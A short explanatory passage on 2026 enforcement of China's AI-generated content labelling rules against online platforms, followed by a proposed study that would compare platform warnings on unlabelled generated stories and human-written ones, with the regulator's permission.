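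Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported in April that regulators had acted against three platforms for breaking the labelling rules. The measures included inquiries, warnings and orders to fix the problem, and regulators penalised the individuals responsible. By May the regulator had expanded its enforcement, according to Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026).

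These reports show that the rules have some effect, but not how much AI-generated text carries a label. To measure that, researchers could post 1,000 generated stories with the disclaimers removed and no declaration, along with 1,000 human-written ones, and count the warnings on each group. In China they would need the regulator's permission, because removing the disclaimers would break the rules they were testing.
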